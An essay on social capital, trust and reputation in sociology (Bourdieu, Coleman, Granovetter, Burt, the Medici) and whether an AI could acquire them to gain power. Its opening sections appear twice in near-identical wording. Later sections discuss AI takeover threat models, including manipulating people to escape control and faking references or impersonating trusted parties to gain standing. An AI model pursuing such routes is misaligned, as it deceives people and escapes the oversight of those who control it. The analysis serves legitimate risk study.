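# Social capital, trust and reputation as sources of power, and whether an AI can acquire them

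## What social capital, trust and reputation are

A café owner who needs 3,000 dollars until the end of the month may get it the same afternoon, on a handshake, from the woman who runs the shop next door, because the two have taken in each other's deliveries for six years. A newcomer to the street who knew far more about lending than either of them, and could explain exactly why such loans are usually repaid, would still not get the money.

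The café owner has what sociologists call social capital, the advantage that a person or group draws from relationships with others. Much power depends on it. Ministers, bankers and party organisers get things done because particular people take their calls, believe them or owe them something. People who debate the risks of AI disagree over whether an AI system, which starts with no personal history, could acquire social capital, and how fast. The answer depends a good deal on what social capital consists of, which sociologists have studied for half a century.

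### Favours, debts and diamonds

The sociologist Bourdieu defines social capital in *The Forms of Capital* (1986) as the sum of the actual and potential resources that come with a lasting network of people who know and recognise one another. How much a person has depends on how many connections they can call on, and on how much money, education or influence each of those connections has.

Social capital takes work to get and more work to keep. Bourdieu wrote of "an unceasing effort of sociability", by which he meant the gifts, visits, services and conversations through which people keep confirming that they recognise each other. Connections help in a time of need only if people have kept them up for a long time beforehand, as if for their own sake. A favour returned on the spot is a trade, but one left open for a year turns into gratitude, which has no set amount or due date. Leaving it open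 is therefore risky, since the other side may never return anything.

Bourdieu allowed that some people can skip most of this work. The heir to a great family name is known to more people than he knows, so an hour of his socializing yields more than an hour of anyone else's. Groups also hand their social capital to a delegate, such as a party leader or the head of a family, who then has power far out of proportion to what he contributed and can use it against the group. Someone must have spent time building the social capital, but it need not be the person who benefits.

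The American sociologist James Coleman approached social capital through economics. In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988), he treated a favour as a "credit slip". If A does something for B and trusts B to repay it some day, A holds a slip that A can later call in. Someone with many slips has power. Coleman's example was the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who can build up obligations among other legislators and use them to pass bills that would otherwise stall.

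The slips are valuable only if the debtors honour them, which depends as much on the debtors' surroundings as on the debtors themselves. In the rotating-credit associations of Southeast Asia, friends and neighbours meet every month and each pay into a common pot, which one member takes home, until everyone has had a turn. If ten members pay in 100 dollars each, the first to collect takes home 900 dollars of other people's money, and her only reason to come back next month is to keep the others' good opinion. Coleman thought such an association could not survive among people with weak ties to each other and to the neighbourhood.

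Coleman's best-known case is the wholesale diamond market in New York. A merchant negotiating a sale hands another merchant a bag of stones, possibly worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, to examine in private, with no formal insurance against the other swapping in poorer stones or paste replicas. The merchants he described were Jewish, lived in the same community in Brooklyn, went to the same synagogues and often married into each other's families. A thief would have lost his family, congregation and neighbours as well as his trade. Without those ties, the merchants would have needed expensive bonds and insurance for every inspection, or they would not have traded.

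Coleman called the property that makes this work closure, meaning that a person's contacts also know each other. Suppose A cheats B. If B knows A's other partner, C, they can shut A out together. Otherwise, B has to punish A alone, and C goes on dealing with A, unaware of the cheating. Coleman claimed that reputation cannot arise in an open structure, one without such links. That seems too strong, since a published record can also inform strangers of misconduct, but any substitute for closure would have to spread that information too.

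The diamond trade outgrew the neighbourhood. *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts* (Richman, 2002) argues that merchants prefer private enforcement to the public courts because diamonds are extremely valuable and easy to carry and hide, which makes selling on credit unusually risky. According to a review of Richman's work from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, dealers are also scattered across the world and each can know only a few others well, so they need an impersonal way to learn who is reliable. Richman argues that private bodies in the trade can threaten sanctions credible enough to keep many merchants honest, including merchants who have never met.

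### Why news comes from acquaintances

A drawback of closed circles is that everyone in them hears the same things. The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out why, and much later work depends on his argument.

*The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) defined the strength of a tie as a combination of how much time two people spend together, how emotionally intense their relationship is, how much they confide in each other, and the services they do for each other. A weak tie so defined links acquaintances rather than close friends or relatives.

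If Ruth is close to both Ben and Carla, they probably know each other too. If she spends 60% of her time with Ben and 40% with Carla, all three would be together 24% of the time even if she arranged her days at random. Close friends also tend to be alike, so Ben and Carla probably resemble each other and would get on. It is also a strain to dislike, or stay a stranger to, a good friend's good friend. Granovetter cited the sociologist James Davis's analysis of 651 friendship charts. In 90% of them, it was less common than expected by chance for a person to have mutual friendships with two people who were not friends with each other.

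A bridge is a tie that provides the only path between two people, and hence between their circles. The close tie between Ruth and Ben is not a bridge, because Ruth is also close to Carla, so Carla knows Ben and can pass him news from Ruth. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other close friend, which is rare outside very small groups. Bridges between groups are therefore weak ties, although many weak ties are not bridges. Real networks seldom have just one path between two people, so Granovetter extended the argument to "local bridges", the ties without which news would have to take a long route.

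This is why a rumour that people tell only to close friends soon stops spreading. The friends tell their own close friends, who are largely the same people. Many of them hear it two or three times, but it never reaches the next group, which would have heard it through acquaintances.

Granovetter's evidence came from professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had found their new job through a contact, 16.7% saw that contact at least twice a week, 55.6% less than twice a week but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less. The sample is small, and Granovetter noted in a footnote that most people have far more acquaintances than close friends, so acquaintances might supply most of the leads even if each one were no more useful than a friend. He had no data that could settle this question.

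Testing whether weak ties actually help people find jobs requires an experiment, and it took almost fifty years for someone to publish a large one. In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques, Bojinov and colleagues (2022) analysed randomised trials that LinkedIn, the professional social network, had run on its "People You May Know" feature, which suggests new connections to members. Some versions of the algorithm led members to form more weak ties, and others fewer. Because LinkedIn assigned members to versions at random, the researchers could separate the effect of the ties from that of traits such as ambition and sociability, which lead people both to make more contacts and to find more jobs.

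The first wave, in 2015, covered more than 4 million members and about 19 million new connections. The second, in 2019, covered more than 16 million members, who made roughly 2 billion new connections, sent over 70 million job applications and started 600,000 new jobs. The researchers attributed a job to a tie if a member joined a company where the contact had already worked at least a year earlier and the two had been connected for at least a year.

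In the raw correlations, strong ties seemed to lead to more job moves, as they had in earlier large studies. In the randomised comparison, weaker ties caused more moves, but only up to a point. The chance of a move rose with the number of contacts the two people shared, up to about ten, and then fell. When the researchers measured strength by how much two people messaged each other, the weakest ties caused the most moves. However, strong ties led to more job applications in industries that use less software and fewer robots.

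I would put a good deal of weight on the direction of this result and less on any story about the mechanism.

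## What social capital, trust and reputation are

A café owner who needs 3,000 dollars until the end of the month may be able to borrow it that afternoon, with only a handshake, from the woman who runs the shop next door. The two have taken in each other's deliveries for six years. A newcomer to the street would not get the loan, even if they knew far more about lending than either of them and could explain exactly why such loans are usually repaid.

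The café owner has what sociologists call social capital, the advantage that a person or group draws from relationships with others. Much power depends on it. Ministers, bankers and party organisers get things done because particular people take their calls, believe them or owe them something. People who debate the risks of AI disagree over whether an AI system, which starts with no personal history, could acquire social capital, and how fast. The answer depends a good deal on what social capital consists of, which sociologists have studied for half a century.

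### Favours, debts and diamonds

The French sociologist Bourdieu defined social capital in *The Forms of Capital* (1986) as the sum of the actual and potential resources that come with a lasting network of people who know and recognise one another. A person's social capital depends on how many connections they can mobilise and on how much money, education or influence each of those connections has.

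Social capital takes work to get and more work to keep. Bourdieu wrote of "an unceasing effort of sociability", meaning gifts, visits, services and conversations in which each side keeps confirming that it recognises the other. Connections help in a moment of need only if people have kept them up for a long time beforehand, as if for their own sake. A long delay before a favour is returned turns what would have been a trade into gratitude, an obligation with no fixed amount or due date, so the giver risks getting nothing back.

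Bourdieu thought someone has to spend time building social capital, but he allowed that the person who benefits may have done little of it. The heir to a great family name is known to more people than he knows, so an hour he spends socializing yields more than it would for someone less well known. Groups also hand their accumulated capital to a delegate, such as a party leader or the head of a family. The delegate then has far more power than his own contribution would give him, and he can use it against the group.

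The American sociologist James Coleman drew on economics to explain social capital. In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988), he treated a favour as a "credit slip". If A does something for B and trusts B to repay it some day, A holds a slip to call in later. Someone with many slips has power. One of Coleman's examples was the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who can build up obligations among other legislators and use them to pass bills that would otherwise stall.

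A favour owed is only worth something if the debtor is likely to repay it, and that depends on the social surroundings as much as on the individual. In the rotating-credit associations of Southeast Asia, friends and neighbours meet every month and pay into a common pot, which a different member takes each time until everyone has had a turn. If ten members pay in 100 dollars each, the first to collect leaves with 900 dollars of other people's money, and no contract obliges her to come back next month. Coleman could not imagine such an association working in a city district with a high degree of social disorganisation.

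Coleman's best-known case is the wholesale diamond market in New York. A merchant negotiating a sale hands another merchant a bag of stones to examine in private, with no formal insurance against the other swapping a good stone for a poor one or a paste replica. The stones may be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The merchants he described were Jewish, lived in the same community in Brooklyn, went to the same synagogues and often married into each other's families. A thief would have lost his ties to his family, congregation and neighbours. Without those ties, the merchants would have needed elaborate bonds and insurance, or they would not have traded at all.

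This depends on what Coleman calls closure, which means that a person's contacts also know each other. Suppose A cheats B. If B knows A's other partner, C, they can both refuse to deal with A. Otherwise, B has to punish A alone, and C keeps dealing with A without knowing about the cheating. Coleman claimed that reputation cannot arise in an open structure, one without such links. That seems too strong, since strangers can also learn of misconduct from a published record, but any substitute for those links would have to spread the same information.

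Neighbourhood ties cannot cover the whole diamond trade. In *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts*, Richman (2002) traced the merchants' preference for private enforcement over public courts to the goods they trade. Diamonds are easy to carry, easy to hide and extremely valuable, so a seller who gives credit runs an unusual risk. A review of Richman's work from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, points out that the dealers are also geographically scattered and each can know only a few others well. They need some impersonal way to learn who is reliable. Richman argues that private mechanisms can threaten sanctions credible enough to keep far more merchants honest than any one dealer could know.

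### Why news comes from acquaintances

A drawback of closed circles is that everyone in them tends to hear the same things. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why, and much of the later research depends on his argument.

In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) defined the strength of a tie between two people as a combination of how much time they spend together, how emotionally intense the tie is, how much they confide in each other, and what services they do for each other. A weak tie is a link to an acquaintance rather than to a close friend or relative.

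Suppose Ruth is close to both Ben and Carla. Ben and Carla will probably know each other too. If Ruth spends 60% of her time with Ben and 40% with Carla, all three would be together 24% of the time even if she arranged her days at random. Close friends also tend to be alike, so Ben and Carla probably resemble each other and would get on. And it is a strain to dislike the good friend of a good friend. Granovetter cited an analysis of 651 friendship charts by the sociologist James Davis, who found that in 90% of them, people had mutual friendships with two people who weren't friends with each other less often than chance would produce.

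A bridge is a tie that provides the only path between two people, and hence between their circles. The close tie between Ruth and Ben is not a bridge. Ruth is also close to Carla, so Carla knows Ben and can pass him news from Ruth. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other close friend, which is unlikely outside very small groups. Bridges between groups are therefore weak ties, although many weak ties are not bridges. Large networks seldom have just one path between two people, so Granovetter extended the argument to "local bridges", the ties without which news would have to take a long detour.

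A rumour that people tell only to close friends soon stops spreading, because those friends tell their own close friends, who are largely the same people. Many of them hear it two or three times, while the next group never hears it. The rumour reaches other groups when people also tell acquaintances.

Granovetter's own evidence came from professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who had found their new job through a contact, 16.7% saw that contact at least twice a week, 55.6% less often than that but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less. The sample is small, and Granovetter himself noted in a footnote that, because most of anyone's ties are weak, acquaintances might supply most of the leads even if each one were no more useful than a friend. He had no data that could settle the question.

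Testing whether weak ties themselves help people find jobs takes an experiment, and a large one appeared almost fifty years later. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques, Bojinov and colleagues, 2022) analysed randomised trials that LinkedIn had run on its "People You May Know" feature, which suggests new connections to members. Some versions of the algorithm led members to form more weak ties, and others fewer. Because LinkedIn assigned members to versions at random, the researchers could separate the effect of the ties from that of traits such as ambition or sociability, which may lead people both to make more contacts and to find more jobs.

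The first wave, in 2015, covered more than 4 million members and over 19 million new connections. The second, in 2019, covered more than 16 million members, who made roughly 2 billion new connections, sent over 70 million job applications and started 600,000 new jobs. The researchers credited a job to a tie if, at least a year before the member joined the company, the contact had started working there and the two had become friends on the site.

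In the raw correlations, strong ties looked better for changing jobs, as they had in earlier large studies, but the randomised comparison showed that weaker ties caused more job moves. This held only up to a point, because the chance of a move rose with the number of contacts two people shared, up to about ten, and then fell. When strength was measured by how much two people messaged each other, the weakest ties led to the most moves. The advantage of weak ties did not extend to every industry, since strong ties led to more applications in industries that use less software and fewer robots.

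The direction of the result looks solid, at least for people who use LinkedIn. The mechanism is less clear, because the researchers could see who joined which company but not what the contact did to help. Still, these ties took little effort. A member who accepted a suggested connection and exchanged few or no messages with the new contact became measurably more likely to move to that contact's company.

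A weak tie may provide information without a recommendation. Granovetter noted that applicants who read about a job in a newspaper, or hear about it at fifth hand, get no recommendation with the news. In his survey, 39.1% of the leads came directly from an employer the job changer already knew, and 45.3% came through a single go-between. He thought trust in leaders works in much the same way, with people trusting a leader when someone they know can vouch for him from personal knowledge and, if necessary, put in a word with him on their behalf.

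### Brokers and close-knit groups

Ronald Burt, another American sociologist, focused on the gaps that ties cross rather than on the ties themselves. A structural hole is a gap between people or groups with no direct link, and a broker is someone whose ties span it, so that others must go through the broker. The two groups may well know of each other, but they are busy with their own affairs and do not follow what happens on the other side.

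*The Network Structure of Social Capital* (Burt, 2000) compares two imaginary people, James and Robert, who each have six strong ties and one weak tie. All of James's contacts belong to one group. Robert can reach everyone in that group, but he also has a contact in each of two others. Almost half of the indirect connections in the network run through Robert, compared with about 5% through James. As a result, Robert hears more information, sooner and with less repetition. He can also influence whose interests win when he brings two sides together, and he can present himself differently to each because they rarely talk to each other.

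James's contacts, unlike Robert's, can act together against anyone who cheats him. They can also act together against James if he cheats one of them, which is a good reason to lend him money. Because Robert's contacts are not connected to each other, he has freedom to manoeuvre, but they lack this protection. People are likely to find a broker like Robert useful and to be a little wary of him.

Burt read the evidence as favouring brokerage over closure as a source of advantage, with exceptions, though he concentrated on senior managers and organisations because he had found the best data there. He also thought the two work together. For example, a trader may hear of a bargain through a distant contact but need close colleagues to put up the money quickly. Burt reported that closure is associated with distrust and character assassination about as strongly as with trust, presumably because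 people in a close-knit network repeat and reinforce whatever opinion of someone is already circulating.

### Trust, reputation and authority

People use these words interchangeably in everyday speech and often in arguments about AI. Trust is one party's willingness to depend on another in a particular matter when the other could let it down. The café owner's neighbour may trust him with 3,000 dollars but not with her car. Reputation is what others believe about a party based on its known past conduct. A track record is the observable history of that conduct.

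*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, draws a clear distinction between reputation and trust. The paper is about how AI agents (AI models that carry out many steps by themselves, using tools such as a browser or email) should decide which other agents or people to hand work to. It treats reputation as a public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold that whoever hands out the work sets for each task. A client might hire a translator with forty good jobs behind her to translate a restaurant menu but turn her down for a merger contract, because the contract has a higher threshold even though her reputation is the same.

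The paper is not quite consistent, since elsewhere it treats trust as a degree of belief that the other party will do the task as intended. The two uses are compatible, because a reputation informs the belief and the belief has to reach the threshold. A more important problem is that if reputation is simply the history, nobody can have a false reputation. People do believe in track records that never existed, so it helps to distinguish the belief from the history. Tomašev and colleagues do recognize that even a genuine history can mislead, because an agent could build up a high score by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks.

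Authority is the accepted right to decide for others or to speak in their name. It can exist without trust or reputation. A new manager can give instructions on her first morning, before anyone knows whether she is any good, and a tax inspector does not need the taxpayer's trust. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations. It means the range of instructions that people carry out without much thought once they accept someone's authority. They also propose tying authority to trust, so that an agent with little trust would work under spending caps and compulsory oversight, while one with a strong reputation would work with little intervention. Standing is a convenient word for the combination of trust, reputation and authority that lets a party obtain other people's cooperation.

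### What reading does not supply

Coleman contrasted social capital with human capital, the economists' term for a person's skills and knowledge. Social capital exists in the relations between people rather than in any one person, and nobody can acquire it alone.

Suppose a diamond dealer kept a perfect diary of every favour, debt, quarrel and marriage in the trade for thirty years. Someone who read it would know whom to approach and what to say, but the other merchants would not hand that reader a bag of stones, because they owe their favours to the dealer. The asset is non-textual in the sense that reading about a relationship does not make the reader a party to it. An AI model that has learned from a very large amount of writing starts in the same position as the diary's reader.

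On Bourdieu's account, social capital includes knowing who is connected to whom and being skilled at using those connections, and a good reader can acquire much of that. Some texts, such as a letter of recommendation or a professional licence, also convey standing, but they do so because of who signed them and whose name they carry. People can also build a relationship entirely in writing. Two merchants who only exchanged letters could still run up debts to each other, keep their promises and vouch for each other's friends. The diary's reader has no history of kept promises or favours with these particular merchants, but he could start building one right away.

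## The argument that an AI lacks the trust that power requires

The diary's reader knows everything about the diamond trade, and no merchant will hand him a stone. Some writers on AI think a very intelligent machine would be in a similar position, with much less power than its intelligence might suggest. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Power in a society is mostly the ability to get many people to cooperate.
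2. People cooperate with those they trust and with those whose authority they accept.
3. Trust and authority belong to particular parties, who have them because of their history with particular people.
4. A new AI system has no such history.
5. So a large gain in intelligence does not bring an equally large gain in power.

If the argument is right, an AI might still become powerful, but getting smarter would not be enough. The third premise is the most doubtful, because someone can have authority without any history, as the new manager does.

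### Presidents, physicists and water pipes

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) gives a clear recent statement of the argument. Patel, a podcast host, had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, its link to power looks weak, since physicists do not run the world. Patel suggests that extreme power may be even less correlated with this kind of intelligence than with height, though he offers no figures.

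He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning. In the real world, power comes more from having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate.

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel therefore expects that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than that a single AI will outthink everyone.

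That is only partly reassuring, because an automated firm could accumulate the trust that a lone AI lacks. A firm can own property, sign contracts and keep its customers when its staff change. Patel does not deny that an AI could seek power, and he grants that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He claims only that training AI systems to be good at jobs like coding does little to make them powerful. His essay does not include the premise about history, but his point applies to a new AI with excellent social skills only if something like that premise is true.

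The political scientist Francis Fukuyama came to a similar view while thinking about economic growth. *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* (Fukuyama, 2025) describes a talk by an engineer at a leading AI firm, who suggested that AI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay more for their water, unionised workers do not want to lose their jobs to automation, businesses do not want the streets torn up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. He thinks a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any person, might understand these problems but could not overcome them.

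"No way" is too strong, since many cities have built water systems despite opposition. Fukuyama also writes that the particular city lacks an implementation plan, which a clever machine might well supply. The example works better if the city lacks someone the union will believe when she promises that nobody will lose their job.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do this because of what other people have discovered and built, and how much of that he can use depends on whether others employ him, listen to him or give him rights. An AI could read much of what Bob's society knows,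 but people would still decide what to let it do.

Grace points out that money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness also help in gaining power, and she knows of no reason why greater intelligence should eventually outweigh a lack of them. She cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to be sure what they value or how they will behave, so an employer choosing between an AI and an equally able person has a reason to prefer the person.

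Comparisons among people may be a poor guide to a machine that is cleverer than all of them. Grace anticipated this objection and replied that people already differ a great deal. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, and she put the gap between amateur and random play at perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. This is evidence of a wide range of ability at one game, but not of how much power would come with abilities well outside the human range.

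### Knowing how trust is won

The argument can mean that an AI would not know how to win people's trust, because tact and a sense of who matters come from living among people. It can also mean that an AI could know how to win trust and still have nobody who trusted it.

The claim that an AI would not know how to win people over is weak. People have described how to do this in many novels, letters, biographies and sales manuals, and AI models learn from such text. In experiments, chatbots have already persuaded strangers.

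The claim that knowledge is not enough holds even if the AI has perfect social skills, because the AI, like the newcomer to the café owner's street, would have no history with anyone on its first day.

But this describes only a newcomer's first day. A skilful newcomer might earn trust in six months where someone else would need six years, or she might persuade the neighbour to lend to her without the usual grounds. The argument therefore supports a delay rather than a permanent barrier, and its importance depends largely on how long the delay lasts.

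Money can shorten it for some purposes. In the comments on an essay in the newsletter Understanding AI, one reader noted that he could earn money in remote jobs and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit. Another commenter, apparently the essay's author, Timothy B. Lee, imagined a hostile AI trying to build an army with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers. In most of the developed world, it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and ask what the factory was for. The workers would realise what they were building, and some would report it. Money seems to work best where the people taking it do not need to know much about the payer.

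### Charm, copies and competition

Critics of the argument reply that social skill is a product of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007) that social skills are in the brain, just as mathematical ability is. A machine that surpassed human brains in general would presumably have better social skills too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he included social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. The AI could use it to gain support or escape human control. An AI might not need social skills at the start, because if it was good at AI research, it could build them for itself.

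Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that skilled at manipulation would almost by definition get what it wanted from people, but greater intelligence might not produce such a skill. The computer scientist Ernest Davis asked whether a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but do not rule them.

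A socially skilled AI would understand people, but that may not be enough to give it power. It would also have to win their trust without the history that normally supports trust. This is plausible, because trust depends on what people believe about the past, and those beliefs can be false. Charm has less effect on a bank that requires documents and references from every new customer.

In another reply to Patel, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI, all far more capable than humans and pursuing the same goals. Human organisations must combine people with different abilities, and power goes to those best placed to direct them. Copies with the same goals could skip much of this, since they would not need someone like the Speaker of the House to call in favours before they could agree on a plan.

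Copies of an AI would still need suppliers, a bank and the official who issues permits. A thousand copies could build relationships with a thousand people at once, but they could not earn in a week the trust that a neighbour earns by taking in parcels for six years. The copies might also share a reputation, in which case one copy's misconduct would discredit the rest.

The most damaging reply is that AI systems could gain power without having to persuade anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could hand authority to AI systems even if those systems made no coordinated attempt to seize power. As AI gets better at decisions about investments and supply chains, firms that let it decide will tend to outcompete firms that keep strict human oversight. A human expert also takes years to train, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the cost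 of the computing. Firms that grow rich this way can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more AI.

If this is right, the third premise fails. An AI that sets a company's prices doesn't need a history with the sales staff, because the company has given it the job. Individuals hand over authority too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the AI as an authority figure, some of whom appeared to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, so even a rare habit could involve many people.

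Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a handover but do not measure its speed. Grace's point about untrustworthy employees is a reason to doubt that firms will hand over work, since a firm that cannot predict what its AI will do may decide that the savings are not worth the risk. A firm that gives a job to an AI can also take it back, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to become harder, partly because a firm that did so alone would fall behind its competitors. They also expect states funded by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to represent their citizens.

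### Gaining power without taking it from people

An AI that gained standing would not necessarily disempower humanity. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes the power to do things from power over other people. A researcher who cures cancer and gets rich gains power to do things, and so do the patients who recover. Power over others need not be harmful. A basketball team may consent to a coach's orders because the players benefit. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that resources such as money help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek power to do things, which would not automatically take power from humans.

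They could still lose it if, as Bales considers, AI systems controlled people illegitimately, left them unable to build decent lives, or took over the decisions that shape civilisation. He thinks the most radical outcomes would require AI systems with very strong capabilities and goals so large and long-term that no amount of resources would be enough. He regards the arguments for expecting this as speculative and the matter as unsettled.

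In Bales's account, a weak AI could not gain power over people, while a sufficiently advanced one might have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. He calls the range between them the Goldilocks zone, though he allows that it may not exist. An AI in this zone might do better by trading than by using force, because people could retaliate using AI systems they still controlled. To trade, it would need people willing to deal with it. The argument about trust therefore applies mainly while AI systems still need people, and nobody knows how long that will be.

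### Four ways for a newcomer to get standing

An AI does need people, but it could gain standing with them in four ways. It could earn standing by doing real work for people who can see the results. It could fake a history, perhaps with invented references or false accounts that praise it. It could borrow standing by posing as someone people already trust, or by taking over a system they already obey. A commenter on Understanding AI gave the example of a hostile AI in an Amazon warehouse, where workers pack whatever the computer tells them to. Finally, someone could give it standing, as a company does when it appoints a manager.

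These routes can overlap, since a swindler may do honest work under a false name. Intelligence probably speeds up some of them more than others. A clever newcomer can forge a convincing reference in minutes but needs a year to show that it repays one-year loans.

Past attempts by people and AI systems to use these routes give some idea of how long each takes. Comparing them requires knowing whom the newcomer had to convince, and of what. A buyer risking 20 dollars on a stranger's parcel needs less convincing than a bank, and showing that you can write good code is different from showing that you are the finance director. The comparison also depends on how long it took before the other side relied on the newcomer, how much money, work or help from accomplices was needed, and how the attempt ended. An impostor whose story fails at the first call to a supposed former employer has gained much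 less than one who gets through an audit.

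## The Medici and the lobbyists: power that lies in ties

In 1400, the rulers of Florence barred the Medici family from public office for twenty years, after some of its members joined a plot to overthrow them. In 1434, Cosimo de' Medici took control of the city and founded a dynasty that dominated it for three centuries. The Strozzi family was richer, with about 296,000 florins in 1427 compared with about 200,000 for the Medici. Cosimo also did not rule through high office, since he held the city's top post for only three two-month terms.

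Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, explain Cosimo de' Medici's rise by the ties among 92 families in Florence's political elite. They used the historian Dale Kent's work on the period to record which families had married into each other, traded together, formed partnerships, lent each other money or done each other favours.

### Followers who did not know each other

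By the late 1420s, the elite had split into a Medici party and a looser group of opponents, whom historians call the oligarchs. According to tax records, the two sides had similar wealth, although people at the time described the split as a fight between old money and "new men", the families who had only recently gained the right to hold office. The median family on the Medici side had 20,874 florins, and the median oligarch family 21,053. The oligarchs included few new men, but the Medici party included many families of both kinds.

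Marriage and business ties predict much better which side a family took. Padgett and Ansell grouped the families by those ties alone. Of the families that had regular access to the rest of the elite only through the Medici, 93% joined the Medici party. Of the other families that took a side, 82% joined the oligarchs.

The Medici party had two halves. One was made up of old, respected families in other parts of the city, whom the Medici married. Only 14% of Medici marriages were within their own quarter, compared with 36% for a group of the grandest oligarch families. The other half lived nearby and included many new men, and the Medici did business with them or lent them money. With one exception, the Medici did not do business with the supporters they married.

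The two halves had little to do with each other. They lived in different places, and the old families looked down on the new men and rarely married them. If a merchant near the Medici palace wanted something from a grand family across the river, he had to ask the Medici. The Medici's in-laws also had few other marriage ties. The median one had married into only two other families in the data, compared with 4.5 or 6.5 for the in-laws of leading oligarch families, depending on which leaders Padgett and Ansell counted.

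This also made it hard for followers to rebel, since they lacked the contacts and trust to plan together. Each half could believe that Cosimo was really on its side, because the halves rarely shared what they knew and he rarely said anything definite. He typically ended a meeting with a petitioner by promising to look into the matter.

The oligarchs were much more closely intermarried, which should have helped them act together if closure always works as Coleman described. In September 1434, their leader Rinaldo Albizzi told his supporters to bring their troops to a square and seize the government. (Padgett and Ansell's article gives the year as 1433, apparently a slip, since Cosimo was already in exile.) Only some of them came, and those who did looked around to see who else was there, talked it over and began to leave. The Medici's supporters gathered at the government palace at once, although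 Cosimo and his brother were in Venice. Cosimo came home in triumph without a battle.

Padgett and Ansell's explanation is that the oligarchs had too many families of equal rank, each with a claim to lead and its own private conversations. I find this plausible, though one chaotic morning is weak evidence for it. A close-knit group may be good at punishing a cheat, where everyone knows what to do, but still struggle to agree on whom to follow.

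### Measuring a position between other people

In Alabama Public Radio's *Are You Important* (2014), the economist Matthew Jackson pointed out that the Medici did not have many more connections than some other families, so the number of connections alone cannot explain their power. In a small version of the marriage network that teachers often use, the Medici had only 50% more links than the next most connected families.

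Betweenness centrality measures how often a party lies on the shortest route between two others. For each pair of other families, find all the shortest chains of marriages that connect them and work out what fraction of those chains pass through the family in question. The average over all pairs is that family's betweenness. In symbols, the score of family k in a network of n families is

b_k = Σ [P_k(ij) / P(ij)] ÷ [(n − 1)(n − 2) / 2]

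where P(ij) is the number of shortest chains between families i and j, and P_k(ij) is how many of them include k. The sum runs over all pairs that do not include k.

In the small network, two shortest chains connect the Barbadori and the Guadagni, one through the Medici and the Albizzi and the other through the Medici and the Tornabuoni. For this pair, the Medici therefore score 1, the Albizzi ½ and the Strozzi 0. Over all pairs, the Medici average 0.522, so they lie on about half of the shortest chains. The Guadagni are second with 0.255.

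The Medici's lead depends on which families and ties are in the data. In the teaching slides *Case study on centrality*, Castillo calculates the scores for a larger marriage network and a network of loans.

| Network | Medici | Strozzi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marriages among a small set of leading families | 0.522 | 0.103 |
| 157 marriages among 96 families | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 125 loans among 72 families | 0.53 | 0.03 |

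In the larger marriage network, the Strozzi have higher betweenness than the Medici. This makes the popular story that the Medici won because they were at the center of the marriage network doubtful. Padgett and Ansell's argument still holds, because it concerns how much the Medici's own followers depended on them, and a family can be central to the whole city without having any such followers. Betweenness also counts only the shortest paths, so it misses that someone who usually goes through the Strozzi may have another route that is only one step longer.

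Padgett and Ansell used betweenness to measure how far each party's ties ran through one or a few families. For marriages, this concentration was 0.362 in the Medici party and 0.184 among the oligarchs. For business ties and loans, it was 0.429 and 0.198.

Burt's measure, called constraint, requires less data. It covers only a person's own contacts and the ties among them, and it shows how far those contacts hem the person in. The formula for person i is

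c_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here, p_ij is the share of i's time and effort that goes to contact j. The second term adds j's indirect effect through each other contact q, which is the share of i's effort that goes to q multiplied by the share of q's effort that goes to j. If much of i's effort goes to people who devote much of their own effort to j, i cannot easily bypass j.

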